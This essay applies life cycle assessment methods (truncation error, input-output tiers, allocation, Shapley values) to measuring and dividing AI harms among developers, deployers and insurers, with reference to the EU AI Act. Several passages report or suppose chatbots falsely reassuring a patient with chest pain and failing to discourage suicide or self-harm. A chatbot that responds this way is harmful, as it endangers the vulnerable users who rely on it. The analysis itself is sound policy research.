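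## How much harm a boundary leaves out

Pooling results with other insurers would give C a reliable count only of delayed care. It would leave out members whom the chatbot frightened for no reason, and the people who labelled disturbing text for A's model. ISO 14044 requires an assessor to judge whether such omissions would significantly change the conclusions, and the assessor can't do that without some idea of how much is missing. Researchers in life cycle assessment (LCA) call the missing amount truncation error, and have argued for decades about its size.

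### Adding up the tiers

A carmaker burns some fuel itself. It also buys steel from a company that buys electricity from a power station that buys coal. The economist Wassily Leontief found a way to add up such chains using an input-output table, which records what each industry in an economy buys from every other. Suppose y is what the final customer buys, and A is a grid of numbers showing how much each industry must buy from each of the others to produce one unit of output. Everything the economy has to produce is then

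y + Ay + A²y + A³y + … = (I − A)⁻¹y

The first term is the car, Ay is what the carmaker buys, A²y is what its suppliers buy, and so on. I is the identity matrix, which works like 1 in ordinary multiplication. To get the total burden, the assessor multiplies the result by each industry's direct burden per unit of output. An assessor who stops after two upstream tiers keeps I + A + A² and drops everything from A³ onwards.

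The arithmetic is easier when each tier adds a fixed fraction r of the burden added by the one before. If the direct burden is d, the total is d ÷ (1 − r), and an assessor who stops after n upstream tiers misses a fraction rⁿ⁺¹ of that total. Suppose product P has a direct burden of 10 and each tier adds half as much as the last, while product Q has a direct burden of 6 and each tier adds 0.8 times as much.

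| What the assessor counts | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Direct burden only | 10 | 6 |
| Plus one upstream tier | 15 | 10.8 |
| Plus two tiers | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Plus three tiers | 18.8 | 17.7 |
| Plus four tiers | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| All tiers | 20 | 30 |

An assessor who stops after two tiers would recommend Q, although its true burden is 50% higher than P's. The same cut-off leaves out 12.5% of P's burden and 51% of Q's, so applying one rule to both products is not enough to make the comparison fair. Lenzen notes in *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI* that the same cut-off may capture different shares of the supply chains of a plastic bottle and a glass one. *Differential Convergence of Life‐Cycle Inventories toward Upstream Production Layers* (Lenzen, 2002) uses real cases to show that products can change rank as the boundary widens. One case compares ways of travelling from Sydney to Melbourne by the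 land they require.

Going further up the supply chain quickly becomes impractical. In Lenzen's Australian data, covering one tier required evaluating about 100 suppliers, and covering two required evaluating about 10,000 chains of inputs. At the same rate, a third tier would require evaluating about a million.

### How big is the error?

*Errors in Conventional and Input‐Output—based Life—Cycle Inventories* (Lenzen, 2000) put the truncation error of conventional studies "on the order of 50%" for some products. In the Australian energy figures, a study of electricity generation was acceptably complete after one tier, because power stations burn most of the fuel themselves. For everything else, even a two-tier study missed between 20% and 50%. American figures in *Life cycle emission distributions within the economy* are similar. An assessor would need to model five tiers of suppliers to capture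 at least 90% of several kinds of air pollution and toxic releases for three-quarters of the commodities in the economy.

A more recent estimate is much lower. For *Hybridization of complete PLCA and MRIO databases* (2020), Agez, Wood and colleagues wrote software to fill gaps in ecoinvent, a database of industrial processes that many LCA practitioners rely on. The software compared each process with purchases by the matching industry in a worldwide input-output table, then added inputs that seemed to be missing. The climate impact of the corrected processes rose by a median of 7% and a mean of 14%, and their human toxicity impact rose by a mean of about 30%.

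The two results are further apart than they look. An error of 50% means that half of the true total was missing, so correcting it would double the reported total, while a rise of 14% means that only about an eighth was missing. P and Q happen to match these results closely, since correcting P's result would raise it by 14% and correcting Q's would double it.

Part of the gap comes from what the researchers compared. Lenzen considered a study that follows a supply chain for a few tiers and then stops. Ecoinvent links its processes, so a calculation can follow them through many tiers, and the errors come mainly from purchases that nobody entered. Agez and colleagues also corrected for these omissions cautiously. For example, if ecoinvent listed any electricity for a process, they assumed that it listed all the electricity the process used. They describe their figures as probable underestimates.

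Agez and colleagues found that the missing inputs were mostly services, such as business travel, wholesale trade and research. An engineer listing the inputs to a solar panel would think of glass and silicon before business travel. These omissions matter most when the options being compared have similar emissions. Agez and colleagues warn that a comparison of solar and wind power could easily go wrong without the correction, because both have large gaps and similar emissions. The ranking of coal and gas would probably stay the same.

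Ward, Wenz and colleagues (2018) applied different cut-off rules and methods to the same input-output data in *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis*. They found that a stricter rule, the obvious way to reduce the error, had "only limited influence", while the choice of method could change the estimated error considerably.

A stricter rule can still leave out much of a product's burden. If a product has 100 minor inputs, each responsible for 0.4% of its burden, a rule that ignores anything below 1% leaves out 40% of the total, and so does one that ignores anything below 0.5%. A stricter rule also doesn't help with inputs that are missing from the data altogether, as services often are. Ward and colleagues recommend first doing a rough analysis of the whole economy to find the large upstream burdens, then studying those in detail.

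### Can averages fill the gap?

Roughly speaking, a hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) combines detailed data on the main processes with industry averages from an input-output table for the rest. This makes the assessment more complete, but an average for "agriculture" may describe a particular crop poorly.

Filling a data gap with a sector average can make an estimate less accurate, as Yang, Heijungs and Brandão (2017) showed in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) does not necessarily yield more accurate results*. They invented an economy that produces only corn, wheat, energy, machines and popcorn, where making a kilogram of popcorn releases a total of 3.55 kg of carbon dioxide. An assessor with no data on corn would report 2.36 kg, which is 34% too low. Filling the gap with an average for agriculture would give 5.87 kg, which is 65% too high, because growing wheat releases far more carbon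 dioxide than growing corn. When they gave wheat the same direct emissions as corn, filling the gap improved the estimate.

Pomponi and Lenzen (2018), in *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, accepted the mathematics but replied that no real economy looks like this. They compared economies by a number called the dominant eigenvalue, which works much like r in the example of P and Q. The higher it is, the more slowly the tiers shrink and the more an assessor leaves out by stopping early. It was 0.12 in the popcorn economy, but in the real economies they listed it ranged from 0.39 in Rwanda to 0.82 in Italy, so P's 0.5 and Q's 0.8 are both realistic. They also objected that Yang and colleagues had merged two unusually different crops.

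Perkins and Suh (2019), in *Uncertainty Implications of Hybrid Approach in LCA*, tried both methods on a real jacket. The original study covered 193 processes. Perkins and Suh used American economic data to add 36 kinds of input that it had left out, such as company management, and the average estimate of the jacket's greenhouse gas emissions rose by 38%. After each addition, they varied the uncertain numbers at random 1,000 times. The spread of the results stayed at about 3% to 4% of the average, so the extra data hardly reduced the estimate's precision.

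That is reassuring about precision, but Yang and colleagues could still object that a larger estimate is not necessarily more accurate. Perkins and Suh acknowledge that truncation error can hardly be measured directly, because assessors have no data on what they leave out and would include it if they did. Pomponi and Lenzen seem right about the typical case, but the popcorn example is still a good warning about filling a gap with an average of very different things.

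Even with economy-wide data, researchers disagree about the size of the error. Weinold and Majeau-Bettez (2025), in *A Unifying Theory of Hybrid Life-Cycle Assessment*, cite estimates ranging from 5–16% to 30–80% and say that how to choose a boundary consistently is an unresolved problem. They distinguish "known unknowns", such as an input whose supply chain is unknown, from "unknown unknowns", which the assessor does not realise exist. An input-output table can reveal some of the unknown unknowns. For example, it records that carmakers buy insurance, which someone assessing a car might not have thought of.

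### Cut-off rules in AI

AI regulators also use cut-off rules, though they seldom call them that. The EU's threshold for training computation exempts most smaller models from its strictest duties, and the European Commission's Code gives its four named risks a firmer place in the assessment than any others. Incident-reporting laws add a severity cut-off. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, complain that the EU's definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that common sense would call serious. They estimate that existing reporting laws don't cover the vast majority of the world's AI deployments.

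These rules are defensible for catastrophes. If one engineered pandemic could do more damage than all faulty chatbots combined, regulators should look hardest at the few models that might help cause one. But the threshold is a poor guide to ordinary harm. Suppose two models above it each lead to 400 serious injuries a year, and 300 smaller models below it lead to five each. The threshold leaves out 1,500 of the 2,300 injuries, or 65%. Lowering it to include 20 of the smaller models would still leave out 61%.

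A lower threshold would also mostly extend the same tests to more models. It would still leave out harms to data labellers and to patients who misunderstand a correct answer. These harms, like the services left out of ecoinvent, are missing because assessors don't record them.

In a supply chain, the contributions of distant tiers eventually shrink, because a dollar's worth of output normally requires less than a dollar's worth of inputs. The effects of an AI model don't necessarily shrink this way. A false rumour may reach more people at each step, in which case r is above 1 and the total grows without limit until something stops the spread. Some harms also don't appear in any single tier, such as when ten lenders reject the same borrower because they share a model. An assessor who has examined the model and its immediate users therefore can't assume that the harm beyond them is minor.

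### What AI researchers measure

Researchers have studied where AI assessments look, which is easier to establish than how much harm they miss. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, collected 791 measures of whether AI systems respect ethical principles such as fairness and privacy. They took them from 257 computing papers, nearly all published between 2017 and August 2023. They then recorded which part of the system each one measured, counting a measure more than once if it covered several parts:

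| Part of the system | Share of the 791 measures |
|---|---|
| Model | 57.3% |
| Output | 42.6% |
| Interaction between user and output | 25.4% |
| Data or other input | 16.2% |

Measures of the whole system were rare, and most of those concerned energy use or emissions. About 90% of measures dealt with fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Rismani and colleagues also looked for cases where researchers had traced a measurement of one component to harm that users experienced, and found none. Only 27% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result, so a developer could learn that its model scores 0.3 on a scale of offensive language without knowing whether that level is dangerous.

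These percentages are not shares of harm, since one good measure of a model might predict far more harm than ten poor measures of user behaviour. The review counts measures that researchers proposed rather than those companies use, and most of the papers predate today's chatbots. The lack of any traced link from component to injury is still a serious gap, because without one nobody can say how much of the harm a model test captures.

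Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing general-purpose models and 248 later sources about these models, mostly from outsiders. They scored each source on seven topics, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly). The topics were bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

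Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' evaluations scored 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers, because the researchers searched for outside studies on each topic, while a developer's report scored zero on any topic it did not mention. Still, developers' reporting on bias and the environment had become less detailed over time. One person at a for-profit developer said evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

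Outsiders cannot make up for all of this. They can test a released model for bias, but only the developer knows how many people labelled its data, in which countries and for what pay. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned this work, and outsiders had hardly studied it. The missing information makes comparisons unreliable, just as stopping early did for P and Q. If A reports that some of its labellers suffered psychological harm and a rival reports nothing, A may look worse to a customer even if the rival treated its labellers more harshly.

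Reuel and colleagues' survey excludes effects on people and society that depend on how someone uses the model, such as loss of trust or growing inequality, because developers can often assess the seven topics without knowing the use. It also excludes tests for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology. So even this unusually broad survey covers only part of the harm that the five approaches to assessment are meant to find.

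### No table of harms

To find out what ecoinvent was missing, Agez and colleagues could consult a table covering the whole economy. The table included only about 2% of the substances and resources in ecoinvent, but it covered the main greenhouse gases. Nobody collects comparable figures on all the injuries, losses and rights violations that involve AI, so an assessor who tests A's model cannot say whether the test captures 90% of the harm or 5%.

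Two public incident databases, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, mostly gather news reports. Mengesha and colleagues treat these databases' counts as a lower bound on the true number of cases. To test how far the counts can fall below the true number, they asked how many conversations in the United States involved a chatbot encouraging suicide or self-harm, or failing to discourage it, when a user sought support.

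The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. For a fuller estimate, Mengesha and colleagues combined public figures on usage:

1. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
2. They estimated that 243 million people in the United States used chatbots each week by December 2025. If OpenAI's figure holds for every chatbot, that means about 365,000 such conversations a week.
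3. They used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly. The share fell from about 60% in 2024 and early 2025 to 8% by the end of 2025. At 8%, about 29,000 of the 365,000 conversations would go wrong.

The monthly estimates add up to 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, though many of the people involved may have come to no harm. The estimate is also rough, because it assumes that people use every chatbot as they use ChatGPT. OpenAI's tests used "challenging" conversations, so the failure rate in everyday ones was probably lower. The database entries mostly came from deaths, lawsuits and published warnings, so the two counts measure different things. But the gap between them is so wide that even if the estimate were much too high, the database would still contain only a tiny fraction of the cases.

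The usage figures also changed the apparent trend in how dangerous chatbots were. Entries in the database rose sixfold, but Mengesha and colleagues estimated that relevant conversations had tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to about a third. After allowing for uncertainty, they estimated a probability of about 59% that chatbots had become safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses grew.

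Undercounting matters more because some kinds of harm are less likely than others to reach a database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studied 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that records favour sudden, alarming events that attract lawyers or journalists. When a child slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot, there is rarely an incident to report. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) counts failures of AI agents and finds that the numbers depend heavily on who publishes, with one independent research site supplying the largest block of records. Companies that are open about failures can therefore look worse than those that hide them. The registry also gives each event one record, however many people it affected.

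### Company records and insurance claims

Developers and the firms that use their models hold much better data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they can collect comprehensive information about incidents involving their own systems. OpenAI's 0.15% figure is an example of what such records can show, but OpenAI decided what to count and when to publish it.

Companies' reports to investors are less useful. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in official filings. When an incident was missing from the filings, the study could not establish whether it had cost the company nothing or the company had not disclosed the cost. The study also covered only companies registered with the US securities regulator. This excluded OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's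 parent.

Insurance claims look promising as evidence of harm because an insurer has checked that something happened and put a price on it, but such data are scarce for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, draws on incident databases, company disclosures and reports that users send to online platforms, and acknowledges problems with each. Company disclosures, for instance, mix harms that may have occurred with harms that the company prevented, such as by closing a criminal's account. An allegation in a legal claim may be false even if it has a sound legal basis.

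Even complete claims data would cover only insured losses that someone had connected to AI. If the patient's hospital bill went to C, C would have a record of the heart damage, its date and its cost, but probably nothing to show that a chatbot had told her to rest. If she never sued, B's liability insurer would have no record of her. Claims could give a fair estimate of what AI costs insurers, but they would give little information about grief, lost trust or a rejected loan application.

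### What would settle it

To measure how much harm a boundary leaves out, researchers have to start with people who have been harmed and work back to the model. For the symptom chatbot, they could take a random sample of patients who reached hospital dangerously late with heart trouble, ask whether they had consulted a chatbot, and request permission to read the conversation. They would then check which cases A's tests, B's complaint records and the public databases would have revealed.

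Suppose the researchers found 40 patients whom a chatbot had falsely reassured, and A's tests had exposed the fault in only ten cases. Testing the model would then have missed about 75% of this kind of harm, though with so few patients the true figure could plausibly be from 60% to 86%. Checking B's records in the same way would show how much a wider boundary adds. The researchers would also need a comparison group, because some of the patients would have stayed at home whatever the chatbot told them.

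A cheaper method is to compare two incomplete lists, as epidemiologists do to count hidden populations. Suppose hospitals list 100 cases, a second list has 80, and 20 cases are on both. The second list then includes a fifth of the hospitals' cases. If it includes the same share of all cases, there are about 400 in total. The method only works well if being on one list does not make a case more likely to be on the other. Two databases compiled from the same newspapers would overlap too much, which would make the estimated total too low.

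Both methods need data that companies seldom share. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting audit records from the organisations that use AI and logging near misses, which are failures that someone catches in time. Aviation already has a confidential system for reporting near misses. The paper also describes how to calculate a range for the true rate of harm. This range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. For harms that are too private or too common for incident reports to capture, Mengesha and colleagues want surveys and provider data. They would not give a figure if experts' estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100.

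For some harms, we may not know for years how much a boundary leaves out. Nobody has a list of people whose political views a chatbot has quietly changed, the way a hospital has a list of its patients. Criminals do not report how they used a model, and Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

An assessor can still work out how large an omission would have to be to reverse a decision. In the invented comparison with the nurse line, the chatbot led to one extra delay in urgent care for every 2,000 bouts of illness. If C counted only answered calls, it would have missed members who gave up waiting and went to bed. If giving up led to more than one delay in urgent care for every 2,000 bouts, the nurse line would be the more dangerous option. C can look for those members in its phone records before it decides.

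## How shared harm is divided among companies

Even if C counted every patient whose care the chatbot delayed, it could fairly say that A and B shared responsibility for the harm, because A trained the model that misjudged chest pain and B sold the chatbot built on it. Life cycle assessment (LCA) researchers face a similar problem, which they call allocation, when they have to divide a factory's pollution among the several products it makes. Ekvall (1999), in *System Expansion and Allocation in Life Cycle Assessment*, cites a writer who called the choice of allocation method arbitrary as early as 1977.

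### One factory, two products

Suppose a factory emits 100 kg of carbon dioxide while making 90 kg of product X, which sells for €1 a kilo, and 10 kg of product Y, which sells for €9 a kilo. Dividing the emissions by mass assigns 90 kg to X and 10 kg to Y. Dividing them by sales value assigns 50 kg to each, because each product brings in €90. A kilo of Y therefore accounts for 1 kg of emissions by mass and 5 kg by sales value. If a rival product emits 3 kg per kilo, a buyer who wants the cleaner option would choose Y under the first rule and the rival under the second.

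ISO 14044 gives an order of preference:

1. Avoid allocation where possible, either by subdividing the process and measuring each part, or by expanding the system to include what the other products do.
2. Otherwise, divide the burden according to physical relationships, meaning how emissions change when the factory makes more or less of each product.
3. If that is impossible, use another relationship, such as the products' prices.

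Mass counts as a physical relationship under the second step only if emissions rise and fall with it. Ekvall, writing about an earlier standard with the same order of steps, points out that mass otherwise fits only a loose reading of the last step.

Subdividing is the least controversial method. If a dryer that handles only Y emits 20 of the 100 kg, the assessor assigns those 20 to Y and has only 80 left to divide. But Ekvall found no case study in which subdividing had solved the whole problem. It can do so only if the work on each product is separate in space or time, as when a factory makes its products in different batches.

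Expanding the system means asking what the other product replaces. If another factory makes only Y and emits 3 kg per kilo, the 10 kg of Y made here could save 30 kg of emissions there. Subtracting that from this factory's 100 kg leaves 70 kg for X. This method gives the best picture of what would happen if this factory changed its output, provided the other factory would produce less. Ekvall warns that such assumptions are often inaccurate.

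Dividing the burden by physical relationships can leave part of it unassigned. Suppose the factory emits 20 kg to warm up its furnace, 60 kg that depend on the amount of X and 20 kg that depend on the amount of Y. Dropping X would save 60 kg and dropping Y would save 20 kg, so neither product accounts for the 20 kg from warming the furnace. The method doesn't work at all if the factory can only make the products in fixed proportions, because it then can't make more X without making more Y.

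Supporters of dividing by price argue that the factory runs because its owner expects to earn money, so a product that brings in half the money is half the reason for the pollution. The drawback is that if the price of Y doubled, X's share would fall from 50 kg to 33 kg, even though the factory's emissions stayed the same.

The dispute persists partly because the methods serve different purposes. Prices help explain why the factory pollutes, while expanding the system estimates what a decision would change. ISO ranks the methods in the same order whatever the study is for, but Ekvall and Göran Finnveden suggested choosing by purpose, and using the easiest method if no decision depends on the choice. The companies' interests also conflict, since the maker of X would prefer to divide by price and the maker of Y by mass. The LCA researcher Rolf Frischknecht proposed that when different people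 control the products, they negotiate shares they can all accept as fair. AI companies do something similar when they sign contracts, but the people who might get hurt take no part in the negotiation.

### Three companies and one injury

Suppose that three failures led to the patient's injury, and that the total harm is 100. A's model gave false reassurance about chest pain. B left out a warning that would have told anyone with chest pain to ring C's nurse, and C had no nurse on call to supervise such cases. Either omission was enough to let the bad advice lead to injury, because preventing it required both a warning to ring and a nurse to answer.

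Under a but-for test, a company's failure caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. If A had fixed its model, the patient would have gone to hospital. If B had added the warning, she would still have had no nurse to ring, and if C had hired a nurse, she would not have known to ring. Only A's failure therefore meets the test, even though B and C together could have prevented the injury. The same problem arises in legal cases where two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. American courts often treat both fires as causes, but that doesn't settle how to divide the damages.

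The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method in 1953 for dividing what a group produces together, and it can also be used for harm:

1. Work out how much harm each combination of failures would cause. Here, it is 100 if the combination includes A's failure and at least one of the others, and zero if it does not.
2. Add the failures one at a time, in every possible order. Each time, charge the company whose failure makes the harm appear.
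3. Average each company's charges over all the orders.

| Order in which the failures are added | Company charged 100 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A is charged in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 66.7. B and C are charged in one order each, so their values are 16.7. The shares always add up to the whole harm, companies whose failures are interchangeable get equal shares, and a company whose failure never makes a difference gets a share of zero.

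The result depends on who is on the list, however. The injury also required the patient to ask the chatbot and believe it. If an assessor counted that as a fourth failure, she and A would each carry 41.7, and B and C would carry 8.3 each. Few people would think she deserves as much blame as A, but nothing in the formula excludes her, so someone has to decide beforehand whose conduct counts as a failure. The method also requires knowing what would have happened under every combination of failures, and the number of combinations grows from eight for three companies to more than a million for 20.

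### What each rule rewards

Suppose a regulator fines each company according to its share of the harm. Suppose also that for every €10 the companies earn from the chatbot, A gets €1, B gets €3 and C gets €6.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | How a company can pay less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 100 | 0 | 0 | A fixes its model; B and C already pay nothing |
| Shapley value | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | It fixes its own failure |
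| Equal shares among those at fault | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | It fixes its own failure |
| Share of revenue | 10 | 30 | 60 | It earns less of the revenue |
| Everyone answers for the whole | 100 | 100 | 100 | It gets the injury prevented, by whatever means |

Under the but-for test, B gains nothing by adding its warning. That may not matter if A can easily fix its model. But if the fix costs 150, while a warning and a nurse together cost 30, A's best option would be to pay B and C to act. A might be able to arrange this with two companies, but probably not with thousands of customers.

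Under the Shapley value, B's fine falls from 16.7 to zero once it adds the warning. The harm then requires both A's failure and C's, so A and C split it equally and C's fine rises from 16.7 to 50. This gives C a good reason to hire a nurse, which would prevent the injury. C's missing nurse matters more once a warning tells patients to ring her, although C might complain that its fine tripled because of something B did.

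Dividing harm among companies by revenue resembles dividing a factory's emissions among its products by price. It is easy to calculate, but a company that gave away a dangerous model would be assigned none of the harm, and a company that fixed its own failure would get no credit unless the fix prevented the injury.

### Duties in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act mainly divides work among companies and leaves compensation to other laws. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, A must give B documentation, even if B doesn't ask, to help B understand what the model can and can't do. The documentation covers the model's intended tasks, its technical specifications, how to integrate it and what kind of data A used in training. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence may not have to provide this, unless the model poses systemic risk.

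If the chatbot counts as a high-risk system, B also needs a written agreement with A. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that Article 25(4) of the Act covers any supplier of tools, services or components, including models. The agreement must specify the information and capabilities that B needs to meet its obligations. While the EU was negotiating changes to the Act, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend duties of cooperation to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches.

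C can also acquire B's duties. Under *Article 25*, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market counts as the provider, although a contract can assign the obligations differently. A company that substantially modifies such a system also counts as the provider. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, adds that a company becomes the provider if it repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use. C would do this if it used an ordinary office chatbot to decide who needed urgent care.

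The Act does not say when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that they do so when the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If B doesn't know how much computation the original took and can't estimate it, B should instead use a third of the legal threshold for that kind of model, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk.

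A third of the computation is a very large amount of fine-tuning. To reach the threshold by retraining all of a model's parameters, B would need about a third as much data as the original developer used, or about 5.7 trillion tokens for a model trained on 17 trillion. If B's transcripts of nurses' calls contain 10 million tokens, the threshold is more than 500,000 times that amount.

The European Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally, and it acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach that threshold. A company whose modification does reach it usually has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model poses systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the new model's risks, because the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen such a large change.

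The one-third rule is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research by Tom Davidson and colleagues on ways to improve a model after its original training. Most of the techniques improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, yet fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The Commission's guidelines allow for this to some extent, because they treat the one-third threshold as an indication of whether the model's abilities or risks have changed significantly, but its FAQ describes the rule more rigidly.

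The guidelines also say that they do not apply to liability law, so B could stay below the threshold and still have to compensate a patient.

### Contracts that move the cost

Companies can partly rearrange these responsibilities among themselves. In an example from the Commission's guidelines, company A supplies its model to company B outside the EU and clearly forbids anyone to use it in the EU. If B puts the model into a chatbot and sells it in the EU anyway, B counts as the provider of both the model and the chatbot. B would then have to give regulators documentation about the model's training, even though it never saw that training.

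Contracts can also shift the cost of a claim between companies. A's standard terms might include an indemnity clause requiring B to cover any claim against A that arises from B's chatbot. Product liability law may still let the patient collect her full €200,000 from A, but A could then demand the money from B. If B had only €20,000 left, A would still lose €180,000, because the indemnity protects A only up to the value of B's assets and insurance. Williams and colleagues note that an indemnity can favour either side. This often depends on bargaining power, and a start-up that buys access on standard terms has very little.

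A clause like this may discourage the company best placed to fix the fault from fixing it. B can test the model, add filters or switch to another supplier, but it can't repair A's weights. If A expects B to pay for every injury, A has less reason to repair them. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), written by a law firm for companies in this position, says that when a customer fine-tunes a model, it is not always clear whether the AI Act's burden falls on the original provider, the customer or both. Companies therefore have reason to settle as much as they can in the contract, including who must tell whom about a fault.

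### Regulating A, B or both

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI consider how governments should deal with companies that modify other companies' models. They define modification broadly enough to include adding tools and elaborate instructions, so B would count but C, which uses the chatbot as it is, would not.

Governments could regulate companies like B directly, for instance by requiring them to register, test the modified model and report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without relying on A. But there are many such companies. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues were writing, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's service for customising OpenAI models grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. Many small firms could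 not afford much compliance work, and without access to the model's internals they might not know they had damaged a safeguard.

Another option is to make A responsible for foreseeable modifications. A might have to test the effects of fine-tuning its model, check who its customers are, restrict risky changes and leave a margin for unforeseen improvements. Several developers already do some of this. The main problem is that A can't predict every change, and can hardly control any of them once it has published the weights. A might also forbid useful modifications to be safe, or get around a ban on certain training data by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning.

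Governments could also rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary injury law. This would burden small firms the least, but it might not give companies enough reason to reduce risks.

Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance and including downstream modifications in any rules for developers like A. Governments should then watch for harm from modified models before regulating companies like B. Any rules for these companies should apply only to those that modify an already regulated model, and only if they knowingly weaken its safeguards or have reason to believe they have created an unacceptable risk. Such a company would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

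This seems a better test than counting computation, because it depends on what B did and knew. So far there is little evidence that governments need it. Williams and colleagues found verified cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", though they think this may be because it is hard to trace an injury to a modification. Their proposal would also do little to help the patient if the fault was in A's model from the start and B had left the safeguards alone.

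### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to show that regulating only companies like B could make products less safe. In the simplest version of their model, a developer first brings a technology up to safety level a, at a cost of a². A specialist then raises it to level b, at a cost of (b − a)². Customers pay more for a safer product, so it earns revenue of b, which the two companies share. Either will withdraw if it would otherwise lose money. If they share the revenue equally:

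developer's profit = b/2 − a²

specialist's profit = b/2 − (b − a)²

Their formulas then give the following results:

1. With no regulation, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever level of safety it receives. Anything beyond that would cost it more than it earned.
2. The developer also does best by investing 0.25. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.
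3. The regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety altogether, because the law makes the specialist do all the work.
4. The specialist spends about 0.240 to earn 0.245, which is just enough to keep it in business. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

A weaker rule can reduce safety more. With a minimum of 0.38, the developer would still do better by investing nothing, and safety would fall to 0.38. Below 0.375, the rule would have no effect, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by investing nothing. A minimum slightly above 0.5 would make the product safer, although the developer could still leave nearly all the work to the specialist.

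Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this simple version, some weak rule backfires whenever both companies get some of the revenue. In one of their examples with three specialists, a minimum for the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields.

Regulating both companies can produce a much better result. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company benefits when the other invests more in safety, but neither could trust the other's promise to do so. The law makes those promises credible, which Laufer and colleagues think may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

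This result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Patients can't easily tell how safe a chatbot is, so B's revenue may hardly depend on safety. In that case, A would have invested little in safety without the rule, so it would have little to cut. A also sells to many firms that no such rule covers, and it could lose their business if it neglected safety. The model also leaves out compensation for injuries, which would give A another reason to be careful.

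It seems plausible that a supplier would take less care when the law makes its customer responsible, as it might after signing an indemnity clause. The EU regulates both, but the supplier's strictest duties concern severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. For an ordinary medical error, the customer could face a detailed safety standard while the supplier owed it little more than documentation.

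### Must the shares add up to 100%?

Some life cycle assessment researchers hold that the attributional assessments of every product in the world should add up to the world's environmental burden, which they call the 100% rule. *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment* rejects the rule with an example. Assessments of diesel, of a lorry that runs on it, and of a waste collection service that uses the lorry all include burning the fuel, so adding them together would count the same emissions three times. The rule can work if everyone assesses only final products and uses the same methods, or if one company sets consistent rules for everything it sells.

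Greenhouse-gas reporting deliberately allows this kind of double counting. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a widely used set of standards, a company's scope 1 emissions come from sources it owns or controls, and scope 2 covers the energy it buys. Scope 3 covers the other indirect emissions of its suppliers and customers. When a haulage firm burns diesel to deliver a shop's goods, the emissions fall in the haulier's scope 1. They can also fall in scope 3 for both the shop and the oil company that sold the fuel. All three could help reduce these emissions. The haulier could buy electric lorries, for instance, and the shop could order fewer deliveries.

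A similar system could work for AI injuries, with A, B and C each listing the patient's heart damage among the harms linked to its business. A regulator would need to give the injury one reference number, or it might think three people had been hurt. But the patient has only one loss, so she can collect compensation for it only once, even if the law lets her claim the full amount from either A or B. Fining every company for the whole harm could lead them to spend too much on precautions. B and C might each spend nearly 100 to avoid a fine of 100, so together they could spend almost 200 to prevent 100 of harm.

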